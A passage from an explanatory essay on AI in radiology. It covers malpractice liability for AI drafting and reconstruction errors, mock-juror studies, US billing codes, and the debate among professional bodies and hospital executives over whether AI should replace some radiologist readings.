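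*Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology* concludes that under existing law the radiologist is usually liable, because the radiologist makes the final decision and validates the AI's result. Under the malpractice law it describes, a patient must prove that the doctor owed them a duty and breached it, and that the breach caused them a loss. The hospital may share liability if it chose unsuitable software or failed to train its staff.

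The review also suggests that official authorisation often shields a manufacturer from direct liability, but that this probably does not hold generally for radiology AI. In the United States, the Supreme Court gave manufacturers strong protection from lawsuits under state law in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), but only for devices with premarket approval, which very few AI products have. Most AI manufacturers therefore have much weaker protection, even if patients rarely sue them.

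#### A draft signed unread

Suppose software drafts a CT report that leaves out a visible lung tumour, and a radiologist signs it without opening the scan. The radiologist had the images and the training to read them, and a careful colleague would probably have found the tumour. Under the proposal, the software counts as assistive and the radiologist is responsible for the error. The radiologist would probably also be liable under current malpractice law, which seems fair, at least in this case.

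But under the proposal, the developer pays nothing when its software writes the words that harm a patient, as long as a radiologist signed the report. The hospital may also have set a workload that left no time to check. If it expects 200 reports in an eight-hour shift, each gets less than two and a half minutes, including the time to open and sign it. Holding only the radiologist liable would let the hospital and developer benefit from the speed while the radiologist carries the risk. Courts can consider the roles of the hospital and the manufacturer if the patient sues them as well, but the proposal gives courts no reason to do so.

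#### A lesion erased in reconstruction

Suppose AI reconstruction removes a small liver metastasis from the image, and the radiologist reports the liver as clear. The radiologist probably breached no duty, because no radiologist could have seen the metastasis on that image. The proposal makes nobody liable for the patient's loss. It does not make the developer liable, because reconstruction software reaches no clinical conclusion and so is not autonomous in the required sense.

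Wagner, Caspers and colleagues (2026), in *KI in der radiologischen Diagnostik*, describe "hidden" AI that reconstructs images or removes interference without users explicitly noticing. They observe that ethical and legal debates often focus on autonomous systems, even though background and supporting software matters more in everyday practice.

The patient could still claim that the software was defective. A new EU product liability directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly covers software and does not require proof of negligence. It also lets courts presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, in some cases where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. But the patient would still need some evidence that the metastasis existed at the time and that the software removed it.

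Raw scan data would be the obvious evidence, but hospitals do not usually keep them for long. Even with the data, an expert might be unable to settle the matter, because the same readings can fit both an image with the lesion and one without it, as in the three-pixel example. The manufacturer could also argue that its software worked as designed and that the hospital had collected too little data.

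The two cases suggest that the ability to prevent or detect an error is a better starting point for assigning liability than the labels "assistive" and "autonomous". The radiologist would then be liable for errors in a draft they did not read, together with a hospital that made reading it impracticable. For reconstruction errors, liability would fall on the manufacturer that recommended a maximum acceleration and the hospital that chose the setting used. Courts would find this harder to apply than a rule based on two categories, and patients would still struggle to prove what happened to a lesion that no image shows.

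### What mock jurors think

In American malpractice cases, jurors often decide whether a doctor was careless. Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, asked more than 1,300 American adults to judge a fictional radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Participants read different versions of the case, in which the radiologist used no AI, the AI also missed the abnormality, or the AI found it.

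When the AI had found the brain bleed, about 73% of participants sided with the patient, compared with 50% when the AI had missed it too. For lung cancer, the figures were about 79% and 64%. The radiologist made the same mistake in each version, so disagreeing with the AI made the mistake look worse.

Such jurors may be judging with hindsight. In the invented example of 1,000 chest scans, most of the software's flags were false alarms, and a good radiologist would dismiss nearly all of them. But a jury hears only about the flag that turned out to be right. Bernstein and colleagues told some participants how often the AI was wrong, which tended to make them more lenient towards the radiologist.

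An earlier experiment, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), asked participants to judge doctors who accepted or rejected AI treatment advice. Participants judged doctors less harshly for accepting advice to give standard care than for rejecting it. When the AI recommended unusual care, doctors gained no similar protection by rejecting the advice.

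Participants in these experiments read short descriptions and did not hear expert witnesses or argue with other jurors, so the percentages do not predict verdicts. Radiologists may still respond to the legal risk. One who fears having to explain a dismissed alert has a reason to order another test, or to agree with the software against their own judgement. Liability rules meant to keep a person in charge could then make that person less willing to overrule the software.

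### Who gets paid for the reading

American billing separates a physician's interpretation from the other costs of a test. Medicare, the public insurer mainly for people over 65, builds most physicians' fees from three parts:

fee = (physician work + practice expense + malpractice insurance) × dollar rate

It also adjusts each part for local costs. Practice expense includes staff, rooms and equipment. Three CPT codes for retinal imaging show how the fee changes with the reader.

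| Code | Who or what evaluates the photographs | Does the fee include physician work? |
|---|---|---|
| 92227 | Clinical staff at another site | No |
| 92228 | A physician or other qualified professional at another site | Yes |
| 92229 | Autonomous software, where the patient is | No |

A clinic that uses IDx-DR bills code 92229. The fee helps cover the camera, operator and software, but it includes nothing for a physician's interpretation because no physician interprets the photographs. The family doctor can normally bill for the visit at which they explain the result, just as they could bill for a visit without the test. If the software finds retinopathy, the eye specialist who then examines the patient bills for that examination separately.

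A manufacturer must therefore consider the billing category when it designs the product. The AMA's revised categories take effect on 1 January 2027. New services often start with a temporary Category III code, which lets insurers and researchers collect data on their use. Permanent Category I codes require stronger clinical evidence, and each insurer still decides whether to pay for services that have one.

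The fee for interpretation gives radiology departments a reason to keep a physician's name on the report. If US law allowed software to report normal chest X-rays without a radiologist, radiologists could not bill for the ones they did not read. The department would save the radiologist's time but lose the fee, unless insurers agreed to pay for the software's work.

The same fee gives radiologists who use drafts a reason to hurry. At a hypothetical fee of $10 per report, the time that drafts saved in the study by Huang and colleagues would raise earnings from about $190 to $225 an hour. A radiologist who spent 20 seconds signing each draft unread would earn $1,800 an hour, and the insurer would receive the same bill for each report as if someone had checked it.

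## The dispute over replacing readers

American law and billing rules keep a physician involved in almost every reading, and some hospital executives would like to change that. Most of radiology's professional bodies want a person to stay involved. Some researchers take a middle position and would let AI handle some cases or tasks alone, leaving the rest to radiologists.

### The case for waiting

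In February 2020 the FDA held a workshop on AI in radiology, where several researchers and developers suggested ways to authorise software that works without a radiologist. ACR and RSNA (2020) replied in a joint letter that June. Ridley, in *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*, reports that the societies were referring to software that identifies normal examinations or rules out critical diseases. They objected that scanners and protocols differ widely between hospitals, that published algorithms often perform poorly on varied groups of patients, and that nobody had a way to ensure that performance would last.

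The societies also said that software that takes the physician out of the reading must be "as safe and effective as the physicians it replaces" (quoted in Radiology Business), which includes using the context of the case and noticing secondary findings. They thought this level of safety was a long way off. According to RAPS (2020), they also thought the FDA was unlikely to be able to give reasonable assurance of safety without stricter testing and surveillance over a product's whole life. They asked the agency to wait until supervised AI was in wider use and had a documented record.

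The societies made one exception in the letter, welcoming software that works alone to find chronic disease in people scanned for another reason and sends the result to the patient's care team. It might find emphysema or osteoporosis in an accident victim, for example. Radiologists often see these conditions, the societies wrote, but the findings end up buried in reports. A radiologist still reads the scan in this arrangement, so the software can add to that reading but not replace it.

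The Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists (RANZCR) took a firmer line than the American letter, which named a standard that software might one day meet. RANZCR's *Autonomous AI Position Paper* (2024) calls for a "human in the loop". In a summary published a month later, RANZCR (2024) says professionals must remain involved in decisions however advanced the AI becomes, because even a small mistake in diagnosing or treating cancer can have serious consequences.

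However, when the paper came out, AuntMinnie's *RANZCR urges radiology AI oversight* quoted RANZCR's president, John Slavotinek, as saying that AI could free specialists' time and end backlogs, provided that doctors monitor it with "continuous oversight". That is a slightly different request, since people could monitor a product continuously without seeing each patient's result. Earlier that year, RANZCR had also joined the ACR, RSNA and two other societies in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, which covers how to judge whether a tool is suitable for autonomous use.

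### What the ACR now recommends

In May 2026 the ACR's council approved a practice parameter for imaging AI, which the college wrote with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM). ACR (2026) describes it as the first of its kind. A practice parameter is advice, and a radiologist with a good reason may depart from it.

The text that the ACR put to its council does not mention autonomous AI by name, and it neither repeats nor withdraws the request that the FDA wait. But its recommendations leave little room for autonomy. Only a "qualified end-user" should use the software, meaning a licensed physician who could do the same reading without it and can judge whether its output is right. The ACR also advises practices not to send out or permanently store AI results until such a physician has incorporated them into the normal report. A practice that followed this advice could not let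 software issue a normal chest X-ray report.

Taken literally, the advice also rules out the exception in the 2020 letter, under which software could send a finding of osteoporosis straight to the care team. The ACR has become stricter on this point, perhaps without intending to.

Under the rest of the parameter, practices should test software on their own patients, log how often readers accept or override it, and decide in advance who may switch it off. The practice and its physicians are responsible for the care they give with AI. The college asks for a competent reviewer where a reader can at least look at the evidence, but the parameter does not cover AI that acquires or reconstructs images, a step at which no reader can do so. It notes that such software can affect the programs that analyse the images afterwards.

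### Katz's proposal and the replies

Mitchell Katz runs NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest public hospital system in the United States. He said at a panel discussion in March 2026 that hospitals could replace "a great deal of radiologists" with AI immediately if they were ready to take on the regulatory challenge. He wants AI to read screening examinations first and radiologists to check only the abnormal ones, according to *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system says he’s ready to replace* in Radiology Business. He expects major savings and better access to breast screening. Sandra Scott, who runs a small Brooklyn hospital with tight margins, called the idea a "game-changer".

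Katz asked his fellow executives why they shouldn't push New York State to change its rules. Changing state rules would not be enough for mammograms, because federal rules also require a named physician.

Another panellist, David Lubarsky of the Westchester Medical Center Health Network, said that his system's AI was "actually better than human beings". He said that for women not at high risk, a negative result is wrong only about 3 times in 10,000. By comparison, if 6 women in every 1,000 have a detectable cancer, roughly as in the European studies, a programme that cleared every woman without reading her scan would be wrong 60 times in 10,000.

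To support the claim that AI is better, Lubarsky would also need the rate for radiologists reading the same mammograms. In MASAI's control group, about 18 women in 10,000 had an interval cancer after double reading, but some of those cancers grew after the screening, so not all of them were errors. Comparing 18 with 3 would be fair only if Westchester had also followed its patients for two years and counted every cancer.

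The replies were angry. Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, told Radiology Business that AI-only reading "would immediately result in patient harm and death". Doctors Council (2026), which represents physicians in Katz's own hospitals, said it welcomed technology that strengthens doctors' judgement but not technology that replaces it. John Whyte, the head of the AMA, took a similar view in November. *What the AMA CEO Said About AI at the HLTH USA Conference* (Southwick, 2026) reports him as saying that AI will not replace doctors, but that doctors have to accept that they need to use it.

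Jack Brunner, director of radiology for Los Angeles County's health department, answered with figures, according to AuntMinnie's *ARRS*. The health department has an annual budget of $9.2 billion and expects a structural deficit of $1.2 billion within four years. Radiology labour accounts for less than 1% of the budget, so replacing every radiologist would save less than $92 million, under 8% of the deficit. This is a good argument against expecting AI to rescue a public hospital's finances, though $92 million would still pay for a lot of care, and Brunner's figures don't address Katz's hope of screening more women.

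Almost everyone in this argument has something to gain or lose. If AI replaced readers, hospitals would save money and radiologists would lose work. Manufacturers have interests on both sides, since Vara sells software that clears mammograms and Rad AI sells reporting tools to radiologists. In *Radiologists Respond to CEO Claim of AI Replacing Radiologists* (Hall, 2026), Rad AI's chief medical information officer, Andrew Del Gaizo, said that radiologists' role would change but that they would not be replaced. He also helped write the ACR's practice parameter, which recommends registries such as the one the ACR runs. These interests are a reason to check people's figures, but they do not make anyone's argument wrong.

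### Dividing the work

In 2025 the medical AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar and the cardiologist Eric Topol proposed what they call role separation, in which radiologists and AI do separate work instead of judging the same finding together. A hospital could divide the work by task. For example, software could gather the patient's history before the radiologist reads the scan, or write the report afterwards. The hospital could also divide it by case, with AI reporting the clear-cut examinations and radiologists reading the others. Rajpurkar worked on the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, in which radiologists gained nothing on average from seeing AI predictions. He also co-founded a2z Radiology AI.

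The usual theoretical basis for combining human readers with AI is diagnostic complementarity. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* explains that people tend to miss things because they are tired or distracted, while software tends to fail on unfamiliar cases or for lack of context. Their errors overlap only in part, so together they could do better than either alone.

When a radiologist and a program miss different cancers, the benefit of using both depends on how they divide the work. In a hypothetical example, each misses 10 of 100 cancers, and 4 of those are the same. If both read every scan independently and somebody settles each disagreement correctly, they find 96. If the hospital splits the scans between them at random, they find 90 on average, the same as either would alone. Splitting the scans saves time, but it improves accuracy only if each cancer tends to go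 to the reader who would catch it, and the hospital has to assign the scans before anyone knows which ones show cancer.

One design avoids part of this problem by having a person read each image first. In a simulation by Ng and colleagues, described in the review, AI served as the second reader of a mammogram only if it agreed with the first reader, and otherwise a second person read it. Across more than 280,000 examinations, this removed up to 87% of second readings by people while maintaining screening performance. The review also describes interviews with 18 radiologists in Denmark and Kenya, who imagined software that would filter out normal X-rays so that senior colleagues could concentrate on difficult ones. But they mostly wanted help to work better or faster, and did not want the software to take over their tasks.

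*Beyond autonomy* (2026), a commentary from a laboratory at Northwestern University, argues that medicine needs AI "teammates" and should stop pursuing AI doctors. Software would assemble data, spot patterns and write notes, while clinicians would supply context, ethical judgement and accountability. It does accept autonomy for low-risk, high-volume work such as reporting normal chest X-rays, so its position on radiology is close to role separation.

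Much of the commentary's evidence does not specifically support teams of clinicians and AI. It cites a Stanford study in which a system built from the best AI agent for each part of a diagnosis reached 67.7% accuracy, while weaker but better integrated agents reached 77.4%. Both systems consisted of AI agents, so the result shows a risk of assembling software from parts. The commentary also cites research in which skilled clinicians gave up correct judgements because the AI disagreed. This is at least as much a problem for teams as for autonomy, because those clinicians would have done better alone. In its clearest success, clinicians spent 43% less time on documentation when using a tool that writes notes during appointments, which is a different task from reading scans.

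### The argument for replacing some readings

The case for replacement is most plausible for a single defined task, such as clearing normal screening mammograms. It then rests on four premises:

1. AI is at least as accurate on the task as the readers it would replace.
2. Human review of the AI's results adds little or makes them worse.
3. Readers are scarce, so patients benefit if radiologists spend their time on other work.
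4. People can monitor the software and correct its errors.

There is good evidence that AI can match radiologists' accuracy in breast screening, where it has found about as many cancers as two radiologists. The ACR and RSNA would reply that finding breast cancer is only part of what a reader does, and their test covers the whole reading. Katz and his critics are therefore partly arguing about different questions, since software can match radiologists at a task and still be a poor replacement for them.

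The evidence that review adds little mostly comes from studies that gave AI advice to readers and measured whether the readers improved. Justifying the removal of the reader requires a different comparison, between AI alone and AI with a reader. In ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist and AI found 15 more cancers than AI alone. A hospital may judge that finding those 15 cancers does not justify the work of more than 55,000 readings, but it would have to accept that the reader contributed something. It could also improve weak review, for example by having radiologists read the images before they see the AI's result.

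#### Are readers scarce?

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that AI would soon replace radiologists. The number of radiologists in the United States has grown since then, according to Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026). Semafor attributes the growth to AI making the radiologists who work with it more effective, and so increasing demand for them, but gives no figures. Rising demand for scans is a simpler explanation.

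Hinton was wrong about the timing. The growth in the number of radiologists is weaker evidence about what AI can do, because law and billing have kept physicians signing reports however accurate the software is. Hospitals have adopted AI as an assistant, and about half of American radiologists use it in some way, according to the AuntMinnie opinion piece *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*.

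The number of radiologists can grow and still fall short of demand. According to the blog ThinkingML, the 2024 workforce census of Britain's Royal College of Radiologists (RCR) found that demand for CT and MRI grew by 8% in a year, nearly twice as fast as the workforce. The RCR forecast a shortfall of 39% by 2029. These figures are second-hand, and a professional body has reason to stress a shortage of its members, but Katz's complaint about the rising cost of radiologists also suggests a shortage. *Local radiologists see AI as a second set of eyes* (Stephen, 2026) cites an ACR figure that radiologists in the United States are about 35% more likely than other physicians to leave the workforce.

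A shortage of radiologists is a reason to save their time by any safe method, but clearing normal examinations reduces reading time by less than it reduces the number of readings. At the reading times recorded in PRAIM, clearing every mammogram tagged normal would have removed about 57% of the readings but only about 43% of the reading time.

Software that assists radiologists may not save them time. In a 2024 European survey cited in *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology*, 47.2% of respondents expected AI to increase their total reporting workload. The RCR seems to share the concern. Its draft guidance, *Integrating image analysis artificial intelligence with radiology reporting workflows (RIS and PACS)*, lists as its first standard that AI must not add to radiologists' burden. If radiologists have to check every output, replacement may be the only use of AI that saves much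 of their time. Scarcity would then be a stronger argument for Katz than his critics allow.

#### Can people monitor the errors?

Monitoring can reveal a large fault, but a modest audit could easily overlook a doubling of missed cancers, as the hypothetical screening programme showed. The practice parameter's method, logging when physicians override the AI, produces no data when no physician reads the scan.

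Supporters of replacement can answer that hospitals do not monitor radiologists much better. If a radiologist misses one cancer in every few thousand normal-looking mammograms, the problem is equally hard to detect. But a radiologist's bad habit affects only that person's patients, while a faulty software update can affect every site on the same day.

### The argument for keeping a reader

The opposing case also has four premises:

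1. Software that works at one site may fail at another.
2. Readers use context and notice things that nobody asked them to look for.
3. Someone must answer to the patient.
4. Radiologists lose their skills when routine work disappears.

The worry about new sites is well founded. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes a large study in which chest X-ray models underdiagnosed disease in women and Black patients more often than in other groups. A hospital that looked only at overall accuracy would miss this, and a hospital serving more of those patients would get worse results than the published ones. But the 2020 letter predates the large screening studies from Sweden, Germany and Spain, and its objection also applies to assistive software. A reader who trusts a program that misses disease in Black patients is likely to miss some of it too. Testing the software locally,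 with results broken down by patient group, would protect patients whether it assists readers or replaces them.

Context helps radiologists, as the patient's history did in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. Developers can give software the history too, and train it to look for more conditions. Unexpected findings are harder to plan for, but noticing a nodule helps the patient only if someone follows it up. The ACR and RSNA themselves complained that radiologists' incidental findings often get lost in the report.

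#### Answering to the patient

Marc Succi, a radiologist at Mass General Brigham, compared AI to an autopilot. He told Hall that planes can take off, fly and land almost by themselves, but he would choose the flight with two pilots "even if I know the data". Many patients probably feel the same about their scans. But pilots can notice problems because they have instruments and a window, while a radiologist who signs a draft without reading it does not provide that backup. Some of Katz's patients may instead have to choose between having software read their scan and waiting a long time for a person to read it.

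Interviews suggest that members of the public want safeguards but do not reject the technology. For *Cautious optimism* (2025), Townsend, Hodge and colleagues interviewed 20 people in Britain about medical AI in late 2024. The participants were cautiously optimistic, but all had concerns, including worse standards of care, alienation, bias, and exclusion of people who struggle with the technology or the language. They thought responsibility for preventing such harms was shared but lay mainly with regulators.

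The researchers deliberately chose people at risk of unequal treatment, so the participants do not represent the public as a whole. Their example was also a system that assesses emergency patients and passes its findings to a practitioner for approval. A screening programme would need to know how many women would accept a mammogram that no person reads, but it could not estimate that number from this study.

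A patient can hold someone to account even if no radiologist read the scan, because a hospital or manufacturer can accept responsibility, explain the error and pay compensation, as the developer of the retinal test offered to do. At present, patients cannot count on this. RCR's *Regulating the use of AI in healthcare* calls for a national deliberation on liability involving industry, regulators, clinicians and patients. Keeping a radiologist at least gives patients a person to ask while liability remains unsettled.

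#### Losing the skill

Radiologists learn what disease looks like partly by reading thousands of normal scans. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* warns that AI could prevent trainees from learning to search an image and could weaken skills that others already have. Its evidence is mostly from experiments in which inexperienced readers followed wrong AI suggestions. These experiments show that trainees depend on the software while it is running, but measuring a loss of skill would require testing the same people unaided over several years.

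Assistance may harm training more than replacement would. When software puts an emergency at the top of the list with an alert, the trainee knows what to look for before opening the scan. If the software instead cleared some examinations, trainees would read the rest without help, but the mix of cases would change. In the invented programme of 100,000 women, clearing 60,000 examinations would leave 582 cancers among the other 40,000, or about 15 per 1,000 mammograms, up from 6. Trainees would get more practice at recognising cancer and less at recognising the many harmless ways a healthy breast can look odd. Supervisors could make up for this by having trainees read old normal examinations, if they set aside the time.

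Replacement also makes it harder to go back to having radiologists read every examination. Under the ACR's practice parameter, practices should plan for working without AI during an outage, and Vara's monitoring is supposed to return every examination to radiologists when something goes wrong. In the invented programme, this would raise the radiologists' workload from 40,000 examinations a year to 100,000. If the programme had cut its staff to match the smaller workload, each radiologist would have two and a half times as many mammograms to read, including the normal ones they were out of practice at reading.
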